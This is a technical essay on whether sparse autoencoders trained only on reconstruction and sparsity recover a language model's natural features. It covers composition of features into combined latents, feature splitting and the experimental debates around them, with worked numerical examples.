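# Do sparse autoencoders recover natural features? The case against training on sparsity and reconstruction alone

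## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and what would count as a natural feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few simpler parts. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by studying its internal computations. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) scaled the method to an SAE with 16 million hidden units, trained on GPT-4's activity. Researchers hope that each part stands for one concept, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence, but the training procedure doesn't measure whether it does. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing the activity accurately and using few parts at a time, and researchers disagree about whether those two demands are enough to recover features that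 were already there.

### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called an activation vector, and each layer computes a new vector from the previous one. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers per token, which define a point in a 512-dimensional space. Interpreting the vector one neuron at a time mostly fails, because single neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

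According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, not to a neuron, and the activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A feature can still be a complicated function of the text, because only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, 512 neurons could hold only 512 features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can exceed this limit. They trained a network to squeeze five features into two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two, at angles other than 90 degrees. Storing more features than there are dimensions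 is called superposition, and it makes features interfere with each other. If five directions are spread evenly around a circle, a feature of strength 1 also registers as 0.31 along each of its two neighbours. Rare features are seldom present together, and a cutoff that discards weak signals removes most of the noise.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some features need several dimensions at once and do not break down into independent single directions. Because an SAE learns only single directions, it could at best capture such a feature in pieces.

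### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Suppose that the activations really are sparse sums of directions. The task is then to find the directions from the activations alone. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an SAE does this with one hidden layer:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $f$ lists the activations of the hidden units, or latents. There are normally more latents than entries in $x$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either silent or positive. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$; together the columns form the dictionary, and their number is its width. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small on average:

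$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model. The loss includes no labels and no information about how the model later uses the activations.

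In a small example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with an offset of −0.5 for each latent. The decoder has no offset, and $\lambda$ is 1. The input is (3, 1).

The encoder multiplies the input by each direction and gets readings of 3, 1 and −2.6. The offset lowers them to 2.5, 0.5 and −3.1, and ReLU sets the negative one to zero. Two latents are active, so the L0 of this input is 2. The decoder returns 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the penalty is 3, and the loss is 3.5.

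The reconstruction is too small, but no other activations would give a lower loss with this dictionary. Activations of 3 and 1 would remove the error but raise the penalty to 4. For one latent whose correct strength is $s$, the loss $(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$ is lowest at $a = s - \lambda/2$, which is half a unit too low in this example. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe this shrinkage as the clearest bias that the L1 penalty introduces.

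The penalty can also fall without the latents becoming any sparser. Halving every latent activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction leaves the reconstruction and the set of active latents unchanged, but reduces the penalty from 3 to 1.5. Repeating this drives the penalty towards zero. Researchers prevent it either by holding every decoder direction to length one during training or by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

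Later SAE types drop the L1 penalty. The table applies each to the same three readings, with no offset except for ReLU.

| SAE type | What keeps latents silent | Sparsity term in the loss | Activations from readings 3, 1, −2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Offset and ReLU, under pressure from the penalty | λ × sum of activations | 2.5, 0.5, 0 |
| TopK (k = 1) | Only the k largest readings for each input survive | None | 3, 0, 0 |
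| BatchTopK (k = 1) | Only the n × k largest readings in a batch of n inputs survive | None | 3, 1, 0, if the batch holds one other, faint input |
| JumpReLU (threshold 0.5) | Readings below each latent's own learned threshold become zero | λ × number of active latents | 3, 1, 0 |

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted for language models, lets the researcher set L0 directly, but it uses the same number of latents on every input, even simple ones. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping only the largest latent activations across a whole batch. Some inputs then activated a single latent and others more than 80. After training, they replace the ranking with a fixed threshold so that the result for one input no longer depends on the others in its batch. Both methods usually add a small auxiliary loss term to revive latents that have stopped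 firing.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains JumpReLU autoencoders with a penalty directly on the number of active latents. This number changes in jumps, so for any single input, a small change in the threshold usually leaves it the same, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, because a few readings always lie close to the threshold, and the training method uses those readings to estimate the slope.

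These changes improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, which is how researchers mostly compared SAEs, but training still traded reconstruction against sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret their latents. They inferred from the similarity to TopK that the latents would be about as interpretable as TopK's.

### What "natural feature" can mean

"Natural feature" can mean at least three things, so asking whether an SAE finds natural features requires saying which is meant. A data factor is something that varied in the process that produced the data. A model variable is a quantity the network computes and uses. A human concept is a property a person would pick out and name.

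The features a person would name can differ from the ones a model uses, as work on the board game Othello shows. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a language-model-style network on sequences of legal moves, then tested whether its internal activations encoded each square as black, white or empty. That is how a person describes the board and how a game program would naturally store it. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use one direction per property, did poorly, and only non-linear probes worked well. For a time this looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

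The problem was the choice of property. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network encodes each square as mine, yours or empty, relative to the player about to move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that this is because the legality of a move depends only on which player owns each piece, not on its colour. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so recovering its colour requires an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which a linear probe cannot compute. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the measurement and found that linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.986 for mine and theirs against 0.745 for black and white, and that the placement of pieces alone accounts for the lower figure. An SAE that returned "black disc on this square" would therefore have matched the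 human concept but not the variable the model uses.

Human concepts can also be coarser than model variables. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the example of "is the letter L", which a model might represent as two features, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. A dictionary containing both would then match the model but score lower on a test for one latent per concept.

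The gap between data factors and model variables matters most for the method because an SAE is trained only on activations. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, warns that decomposing activations in isolation is likely to find features that explain their statistical structure rather than the features the model uses in its computations. In the discussion below the essay, its author agreed that this argument was not conclusive. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same risk and tested for it with evidence that was not used to train the SAE. When they removed their Arabic-script latent's contribution, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. This ties one latent to the model's behaviour but does not establish that the model's computation has a matching unit at that point, and Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are really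 composed of features.

Nobody has a full list of a real language model's natural features, in any of these senses. Elhage and colleagues found it hard even to define a feature, and used the working definition of a property that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to. Much of the evidence therefore comes from synthetic data, where the experimenter builds in ground-truth features and can check whether the autoencoder recovers them.

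Such a check can measure direction recovery or activation recovery. Direction recovery means that a latent's decoder column points in the same direction as the true feature. Chanin measures it by pairing decoder columns one to one with true feature directions and averaging their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Activation recovery means that a latent fires on the same inputs as its feature. Chanin measures it with F1, a score that falls if the latent fails to fire when the feature is present or fires when it is absent.

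A latent can have the right direction and still fail to detect its feature. In the worked example, suppose that (0, 1) is a true feature and that we lower the corresponding latent's offset from −0.5 to −2. The latent's direction still matches the feature exactly, but the latent no longer activates on the input (3, 1), where the feature has strength 1. A researcher could steer the model by adding the direction as well as before, but one who used the latent to detect the feature would miss every weak case.

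### Why researchers expected success

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) describes it as a fundamental premise of SAEs that optimising reconstruction and sparsity together will align the learned directions with the true ones. This is intuitive because a wrong dictionary needs more latents to reconstruct the same input, so a sparsity penalty should count against it. For example, if the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the input (3, 0) needs one latent with activation 3. If the dictionary is rotated by 45 degrees, the same input needs two latents at 2.12 each, and the penalty, which is the sum of the activations, rises from 3 to 4.24. Mathematicians have also proved that the true features of sparse data can be recovered under certain conditions.

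The early experiments were encouraging. In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each data point by adding up about five of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. When they trained SAEs on these data, the decoder directions came to match the true ones almost completely, although the researchers had thought it quite possible that an SAE would reconstruct the data well and still miss the features. The result held for L1 penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3 and for widths from one to about eight times the true number of features. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* was one of the replications that soon followed.

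The experiment showed that this simple method can recover features in superposition, which nobody had been sure of. It tested only whether the SAE recovered the features' directions. The features had random correlations and lacked the nesting of specific concepts inside general ones that is common in language. Even in this setting, an SAE trained with too weak a sparsity penalty had low reconstruction error but recovered the features badly. The same diagnostics gave different results on a small language model, and dictionaries of different sizes often did not match. Sharkey later suspected that those SAEs had not been trained for long enough.

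### The general argument, and where a failure can come from

The loss does not always favour the true dictionary. The input (3, 1) had a loss of 3.5 with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we add a latent that points at (3, 1), it can reconstruct the input by itself with an activation of 2.66, and the loss falls to 2.91. Whether training favours such a latent depends on how often inputs like this one occur, not on whether its direction is a feature.

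Dictionaries can be compared by the lowest average loss that an encoder can reach with each. If another dictionary of the same width allows a loss as low as the true one does, a low loss gives no reason to expect the true dictionary rather than the other. If the other allows a lower loss, a perfect optimiser will move away from the true dictionary even when it starts there. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing a latent in every direction, yet would have no structure at all. Real SAEs have finite width, so this extreme case shows little by itself. The argument is convincing only if someone can identify a rival dictionary of ordinary width, on data that resemble real activations. Even then, the rival may be so close to the true dictionary that the difference hardly matters in practice.

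If another dictionary has a lower loss than the true one, the objective is at fault, and better optimisation makes the result worse. Training can also fail when the true dictionary has the lower loss, because gradient descent may settle on a different one. Korznikov and colleagues observed that the loss levels off early, while decoder directions are still near their random starting points, which suggests that the optimiser sometimes stops at an adequate solution near where it started. With synthetic data, the experimenter can test this directly by comparing the loss of the true dictionary with the loss that training reached.

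Even with a perfect dictionary, the encoder can fail because it determines which latents fire in a single step, whereas classical sparse coding refines its answer over many steps. If the third direction in the worked example were (0.6, 0.8), the readings for the input (3, 1) would be 3, 1 and 2.6. A TopK encoder that keeps two latents would pick the first and third and return (4.56, 2.08), although the first and second would have reconstructed the input exactly. Training can reduce such errors by tilting the encoder's directions away from the decoder's. Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder partly because they were concerned that a stronger method might extract features that the model itself cannot read. According to the Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, the form of the encoder also builds in assumptions about how concepts are structured, and these affect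 which concepts each type of SAE can recover.

The researcher chooses the width and sparsity without knowing how many features there are or how many are active at once. A poor choice can make it impossible for training to recover the true dictionary.

Finally, two different dictionaries may fit the data equally well. If two features always appear together and in the same proportion, one latent for the pair reproduces every activation as well as two separate latents would. No optimiser or encoder can recover the distinction from those activations. Recovering it would require other data in which the two features sometimes occur separately, or evidence from outside the activations, such as how the model uses them later.

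## Red triangles: combinations learned in place of their parts

A network might represent red triangles with one feature for red and another for triangle. An SAE trained on its activations could learn a latent for each, or it could learn one latent for red triangles. Learning a single latent for a frequent combination of features is called composition. Like the latent pointing at (3, 1) in the earlier worked example, such a latent can lower the loss, but it takes up a place in the dictionary that another feature could have had. Demian Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that training will sometimes favour the combination, and that a rare feature may then get no latent.

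### The price of a rare feature

A small example puts numbers on Till's argument. An SAE with three latents and an L1 penalty has three features to learn. Their directions are at right angles to each other and have length one, and each feature has a strength of 1 when present. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. The SAE can learn one latent per feature, or one for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the two together, leaving none for feature 3.

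If we ignore shrinkage for now, separate latents reconstruct an input containing features 1 and 2 with two activations of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. The sum of the two features has length √2, so a single latent pointing along it needs an activation of √2, at a penalty of √2λ. The combination latent reduces the penalty by (2 − √2)λ, or about 0.586λ, on every such input. We call the share of these inputs $p$.

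Now consider an input that contains feature 3. A latent for it costs λ. Without one, the feature is missing from the reconstruction and the squared error is 1, so the loss is higher by 1 − λ. Call the share of these inputs $q$. Because the features are at right angles, their costs simply add up, and it doesn't matter what else the input contains. Dropping feature 3 lowers the average loss when $q(1-\lambda) < 0.586\,\lambda p$, or

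$$q < \frac{0.586\,\lambda\,p}{1-\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.1 and features 1 and 2 together in 20% of inputs, the threshold is 0.01172 / 0.9, or about 1.3%. Including shrinkage lowers it to 1.24%. Whatever the frequencies, at this λ the pair has to be about 15 times as common as the feature it displaces. A penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU, strengthens the incentive because replacing two active latents with one reduces the penalty by a full λ. This raises the threshold to 2.2%.

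The latents for features 1 and 2 would also become poor detectors. If feature 1 is present in 40% of inputs, and feature 2 is also present in half of those, the latent for feature 1 would point in exactly the right direction but fire on only half of the inputs that contain it.

The scheme needs an encoder that turns off those two latents when both features are present, and a commenter on Till's post supplied one. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the strengths of the two features, the latents apply ReLU to $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and the pair then each activate a single latent. This works only because every strength is exactly 1. If both features are present at strength 0.5, all three latents are zero and the input is missing from the reconstruction. Changing the weights cannot fully fix this, because a latent that stays inactive for either feature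 alone, at any strength, cannot give a positive weight to either one and so cannot respond to the two together. The incentive is therefore strongest for features that are either absent or present at a standard strength.

Till considered two remedies. Lowering λ to 0.01 brings the threshold down to about 0.12%, but a weak penalty also does less to align the SAE's latents with features, and Till doubted that any value of λ avoids both problems. Widening the SAE would give feature 3 a latent if features 1 and 2 always occurred in the same proportion, but Till argued that if the proportion varies, the extra latent may represent a second mixture of those two instead.

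Adding a latent for a second mixture reduces the sparsity penalty much less, however. An input with feature strengths 1 and 0.5 has a penalty of 1.5λ with separate latents, 1.21λ with the existing combination latent plus the latent for feature 1, and 1.12λ with a latent made for that mixture. Even if such inputs made up 20% of the data, the new latent would displace only a feature present in less than about 0.2% of inputs.

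Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, use the same losses of 1 for a feature without a latent and λ for a feature with one. They worry that an SAE will use many latents on a common multi-dimensional feature and leave rarer features with none. In their toy experiments, SAEs kept benefiting from more latents when the feature was a sphere of fixed radius. When the feature's strength also varied, which they consider more realistic, the benefit stopped at about two latents per dimension. They could not determine whether SAEs trained on real models have this problem.

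### Two colours and two shapes

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a tiny network with known features. They borrowed the setting from Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023), which took it from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on neural codes. Each object has one colour and one shape. Anders and colleagues used two of each, which makes four features and four equally likely pairs.

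They used the same kind of network as Elhage and colleagues, with four features represented by two numbers. An object never has two colours, so the network stored the colours in opposite directions along one axis, and likewise the shapes along the other. If red is (1, 0), blue is (−1, 0), triangle is (0, 1) and square is (0, −1), red triangles lie in the upper right quarter of the plane, and a latent for "red triangle" points at 45 degrees.

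The researchers made two datasets. In the equal-strength data, an object's colour and shape had the same strength, drawn at random between 0 and 1. In the independent-strength data, the colour and shape each had a strength drawn separately. The researchers trained SAEs with four latents on the network's two hidden numbers, using a grid of five learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003 and five values of λ from 0.01 to 1.

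On the equal-strength data, the researchers examined five SAEs trained with the same settings. All five learned combined directions, and only one learned even a single intended feature. Changing the settings did not fix this. On the independent-strength data, the SAEs learned the four pairs even more cleanly at almost every setting, although the researchers had expected the features to be easier to separate. A few SAEs with high learning rates and low λ learned single features, but others trained with the same settings learned pairs and reached a lower loss.

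One could object that these SAEs were never trained on a colour without a shape. Anders and colleagues therefore made a variant in which 75% of inputs contained one feature alone and 25% contained a pair. More SAEs learned the intended features, but not reliably, and the results showed no clear trend with learning rate or λ.

They also tried a remedy Till had proposed, an extra penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions. Penalising the average similarity changed nothing, because four diagonal directions have the same angles between them as four directions along the axes. Penalising the absolute value of the similarity either changed nothing or made some latents collapse onto each other. Suppose two latents coincide and the other two are at right angles to them. One of the coinciding latents has absolute similarities of 1, 0 and 0 to the others, for a total of 1. To reach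 the empty direction opposite the latent it coincides with, it must pass through a point where all three similarities are 0.71, which raises the total to 2.12. When it arrives, the total is 1 again, because opposite directions have the same absolute similarity as identical ones. Later SAEs with orthogonality penalties use larger dictionaries, where the geometry is less constrained.

### Did the SAE find what was there?

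Two commenters argued that the experiment showed no failure. Ali pointed out that the SAE receives only points in a plane, and that infinitely many pairs of axes describe a plane equally well. The training data did not include the researchers' choice of axes, and a different choice could have produced the same data. The SAEs had found four directions that describe every point, which Ali considered a success.

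Lawrence went further and argued that the data favoured the diagonals. In the equal-strength data, every point lies on a diagonal of the square. An object of strength A needs total activation 2A from latents along the axes but only √2A from a diagonal latent. Lawrence noted that researchers expect an L1 penalty to find true features because it favours lower total activation. The independent-strength data fill the square evenly, and Lawrence said that their principal directions are again the diagonals. In Lawrence's view, the SAE recovered the structure of the data and the researchers mislabelled it.

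Anders fully accepted the criticism of the equal-strength data, agreeing that the actual features were not the ones the researchers had intended, so the SAE was not really learning combinations. Anders also accepted Lawrence's explanation of the independent-strength data and concluded that two sets of mutually exclusive features were not the best way to study the question. But Anders did not agree that learning a different set of directions is harmless, because simple addition recovers the original features from the learned ones in the toy setting but might not in a language model. Ali remarked that the SAE had at least represented all four directions, and Anders replied that this was promising. Till added that the experiment had not tested the loss of rare features, because all its features were equally common.

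Anders conceded too much about the independent-strength data, which do carry information about the researchers' choice of axes. Principal directions are those along which data vary most, and an evenly filled square varies equally in every direction, so they don't single out any pair of axes. But independence does. Along the intended axes, the strength of the colour is independent of the strength of the shape. Along the diagonals, the two coordinates depend on each other, because a point near the end of one diagonal must be close to zero on the other. If the strengths had been independent along the diagonals, the data would have filled a diamond instead of a square.

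Engels and colleagues give a formal test that distinguishes the two datasets. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that either are statistically independent or never occur together. The equal-strength data split along the diagonals, because each point lies on only one of them, while the independent-strength data split along the intended axes.

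The SAEs learned the diagonals anyway because of the penalty. The table gives the average penalty divided by λ, assuming exact reconstruction and directions of length one.

| Data | Latents on the intended axes | Latents on the diagonals | What the SAEs mostly learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 | Pairs, often imprecisely |
| Pairs, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 | Pairs, cleanly |
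| 75% single features, independent strengths | 0.63 | 0.77 | Sometimes features, sometimes pairs |

On the independent-strength data, the diagonals have a 6% lower sparsity penalty although they are not the independent factors. The resulting latents are also poor detectors of pairs. If an object is strongly red and weakly triangular, its point lies between the "red triangle" and "red square" diagonals, and both latents fire. The objective therefore favors the wrong dictionary here, although the advantage is small and the toy example is unusually symmetrical. A penalty that only counted active latents would not favor either dictionary, since both need two latents for almost every input.

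When 75% of inputs contain one feature alone, the intended axes have the lower penalty. SAEs that still learned pairs had stopped at a worse solution, so the problem was in their training, not the objective. Till noticed a similar problem in the equal-strength data, where the diagonals are the best solution but few settings came close to them. Till suspected that two dimensions leave the optimiser too little room to escape poor solutions. Anders reported preliminary signs that larger dictionaries get stuck less often.

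### Combinations of independent features

In *Broken Latents* (2024), Till and a co-author who posts as chanind later ran a test that avoids the objection about the data's directions. They used four features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each was present in 20% of inputs, independently of the others and always with strength 1, so any two features often appeared separately. They gave the SAE eight latents, twice as many as it needed. It learned all four features, but it also learned a latent for two of them together, and the separate latents for those two didn't fire when the combination latent did. Of the other three latents, one was a duplicate and two never fired.

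No feature was lost, because the SAE had spare latents. But the combination was not a factor in the data by any reasonable standard, and the SAE learned it because activating one latent incurs a lower sparsity penalty than activating two. The fixed strengths also met the condition for an encoder to separate the pair from its parts. When chanind and Till forced the encoder to use the same directions as the decoder, the combination latent disappeared, because such an encoder cannot give a latent the negative weights needed to turn it off.

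An SAE with no spare latents can recover independent features perfectly. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024) describes an SAE with four latents that recovered four independent features, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. The inequality above predicts this because the penalty was so weak (λ = 0.00003) that the threshold for dropping a feature was thousands of times below 5%.

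Composition also becomes less efficient as the number of possible combinations grows. With two colours and two shapes there are as many pairs as features, so replacing features with pairs takes no extra latents. Olah's original example has five colours and three shapes, which makes 15 pairs but only eight features. Anders and colleagues expected that SAEs would return to the true features as the sets grew, except where two particular features almost always occurred together. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) describe mixed latents as molecules made of atomic features and give an everyday example. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but describing a tree elsewhere would then take a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the pavement. Separate words for tree and pavement would also make two, but the lone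 tree would need only one of them.

The evidence from real models is indirect. In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom examined SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 and found that most latents fire independently. A small fraction form clusters that fire together more often than chance, and this clustering becomes less common as SAEs get wider. Wider SAEs might be replacing groups of latents with combinations, as Till's argument implies, but they might also be separating features better.

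Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested a case close to the red triangle. They compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", using 200 series of phrases with up to five adjectives each. If an SAE has separate latents for the colour and the object, adding "yellow" should leave the latents for "shovel" active. Instead, typically 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun stopped firing, and more stopped as the researchers added adjectives. In their toy experiments, by contrast, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the latents for each part when the researchers combined two features.

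Combination latents would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. The language model itself may represent "shovel" differently after "yellow", in which case the SAE's latents should change. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, which suggests that some of the information had been present but was no longer visible at the later layer. Bolik and colleagues did not identify latents for particular adjective-noun pairs that had replaced the lost ones.

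### When a combination is a feature

Whether a latent for red triangles is a mistake depends on what "natural feature" means. If natural features are data factors, the test of Engels and colleagues is a reasonable guide. Two properties count as one factor if they always occur together in fixed proportion, as in the equal-strength data, and as two if they vary independently. The same latent can therefore be a mistake for one dataset and not for another.

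If natural features are model variables, whether "red triangle" is one depends on how the network represents colour and shape. Olah contrasts a network that has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape with one that has separate neurons for colours and shapes. In the first, a neuron in the next layer can easily respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. Separate colour and shape neurons don't allow this in a single linear step, because any weights that raise the combined total for the two wanted objects raise it equally for the two unwanted ones. A network with a neuron for each combination therefore has a "red triangle" feature, and an SAE that split it into red and triangle would be wrong. A linear probe for red couldn't distinguish the two networks, since it would work in both.

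Till defines a true feature as one that encodes a reasonably clear quantity, plays a causal role in the model, and cannot be broken down further. A combination can easily meet the first two conditions. Adding a "red triangle" direction to the activations would make the model behave as if it had seen a red triangle, even if the model stores only separate features for red and triangle. Steering experiments therefore cannot settle whether a latent is a combination, so the third condition has to be tested separately. Till suggested checking whether the direction for an apparent combination is roughly the sum of the directions for its parts. Researchers later pursued a similar idea with meta-SAEs, which use one SAE to decompose the decoder directions of another.

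## "The" in mathematical prose: features that split as the dictionary grows

A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, so what looks like one concept at one width may split into several at the next. Bricken and colleagues first described this in October 2023 and called it feature splitting. They trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same one-layer model. In the smallest, one latent fired on "the" in mathematical prose and made general mathematical words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In the largest, separate latents fired on "the" in different subjects. The one for machine learning made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, while the one for abstract algebra and topology did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". The researchers found hundreds of latents for "the" in different contexts.

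The same happened with base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The smallest SAE had one latent that seemed to fire on all base64 text. The middle-sized SAE had three, which together covered the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third until they decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text.

In 2024 Anthropic trained much wider SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and reported the results in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. A single San Francisco latent in the SAE with about 1 million latents split into two in the SAE with 4 million and eleven in the SAE with 34 million. The two larger SAEs also captured concepts missing from the smallest, such as earthquakes, which had a group of latents near the San Francisco ones.

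### Counting splits

Researchers can spot such families by eye, but they need a definition to compare hundreds of SAEs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) based their definition on the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models.

They detect splits with k-sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to k latents. They first train a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and then train a new probe on only the k latents with the largest weights. If going from k to k + 1 latents raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they count that as a split.

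In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, two latents matched the letter L. Latent 7112 fired on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on those starting with a capital. A probe using both latents detected the letter much better than a probe using one, but for the letter N a second latent barely helped. In clear splits like the one for L, adding a latent raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1, so the researchers set the threshold for counting a split at 0.03. They found more splits in SAEs with fewer active latents per input.

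The threshold misses some splits. Suppose one latent fires on 95% of the words beginning with L and on nothing else. Its F1 is 0.974, so a second latent that catches the other 5% adds only 0.026 and doesn't count. The measure also underestimates severe fragmentation, because each further piece adds less to F1 than the one before. If a concept were divided evenly among 40 latents that never fired wrongly, the count would stop at 12.

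### Three explanations

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features, many of them very similar, which an SAE of unlimited width would return. A narrow SAE summarises these features, and a wider one shows them in more detail. If this is right, the exact width matters little, because SAEs of every width describe the same features.

In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till interpreted the same results as evidence of composition. Suppose the model has separate features for "the", mathematical prose and topology, with directions at right angles and strengths of 1. Ignoring shrinkage, an input with all three has an L1 penalty of 3λ if each feature has its own latent. The penalty falls to 2.41λ with one latent for "the" in mathematics and another for topology, and to 1.73λ with a single latent for all three. A narrow SAE has room for only the most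 common combinations, so it learns "the" in mathematics. A wider one can add "the" in topology and "the" in algebra.

Bricken and colleagues also raised a third possibility, that the feature has several dimensions. If its values form a curve or fill a region, no finite list of single directions describes it uniquely, and a wider SAE cuts it into smaller pieces.

| Explanation | What the specific latents are | What happens as width grows | What else should hold |
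|---|---|---|---|
| Finer real features | Features the model itself uses | Splitting stops when the model's features run out | A specific latent affects predictions in ways that general ones added together cannot |
| Combinations | Sums of more general features | Splitting continues while further combinations are common enough | A specific latent's direction is roughly the sum of its parts |
| Curve or region | Neighbouring pieces of one feature | Splitting may have no natural end | Values between the pieces occur in real text and mean something to the model |

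### Finer features or combinations?

Bricken and colleagues had a reason to expect the model itself to represent "the" in physics text as a single feature. If it represented "the" and physics separately, it would have to add their effects on the next word. A physics context would then boost "Lagrangian" by as much after any other word as after "the". A joint feature would allow a sharper prediction. They accepted that the L1 penalty might also be pushing the SAE towards combinations, but thought the model's own joint features were at least part of the explanation.

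The subject-specific predictions they observed fit both accounts. A joint feature for "the" in topology would favour "quotient", but so would the sum of one direction favouring nouns and another favouring topological words. A test to separate the accounts would check whether the latent favours "quotient" more than the two directions do together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that splitting calls for a causal test of whether the new latents have distinct roles.

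The latents for "the" also point in similar directions, which is just as ambiguous. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to the latents' similar effects on the next word, while Till attributed it to the component they share. Till's proposed penalty on similar directions offers a partial test, because it should hardly affect reconstruction if the model's features are close to orthogonal. A commenter tried the penalty on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same sparsity. That is mildly encouraging for Till, but the commenter reported the angles between the new latents without saying what those latents represented.

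Theory gives a better reason to doubt that splitting reveals the model's own features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the best possible solutions to the L1 objective, leaving aside the limits of the encoder. In such a solution, no latent can fire only on inputs where another latent also fires, unless the two point in the same direction. A latent for "labrador" therefore cannot coexist with a latent for all dogs. Splitting removes the conflict by replacing the general latent with one for each breed, since no dog belongs to two breeds. This would happen whether or not the language model had a general feature for dogs, so the absence of a general dog latent from a wide SAE is little evidence of whether the model has that feature.

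Dorrell tested the prediction on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. None of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of its 3,700 active latents broke the rule on the kind of text used in training. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, where the SAE had not been optimised to avoid nested latents. Most of these violations involved a general latent and a more specific one.

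The analysis also undermines the idea that an unlimited dictionary would return the true features. Representing an input with one latent that points straight at it gives a lower loss than combining two that point in different directions, so the best solution at sufficient width has a separate latent for every direction in which the data lie. A cross-shaped toy dataset has four such directions, and Dorrell's SAE used only four of its 30 latents on it. But if features occur together in varying proportions, the data lie in far more directions than there are features.

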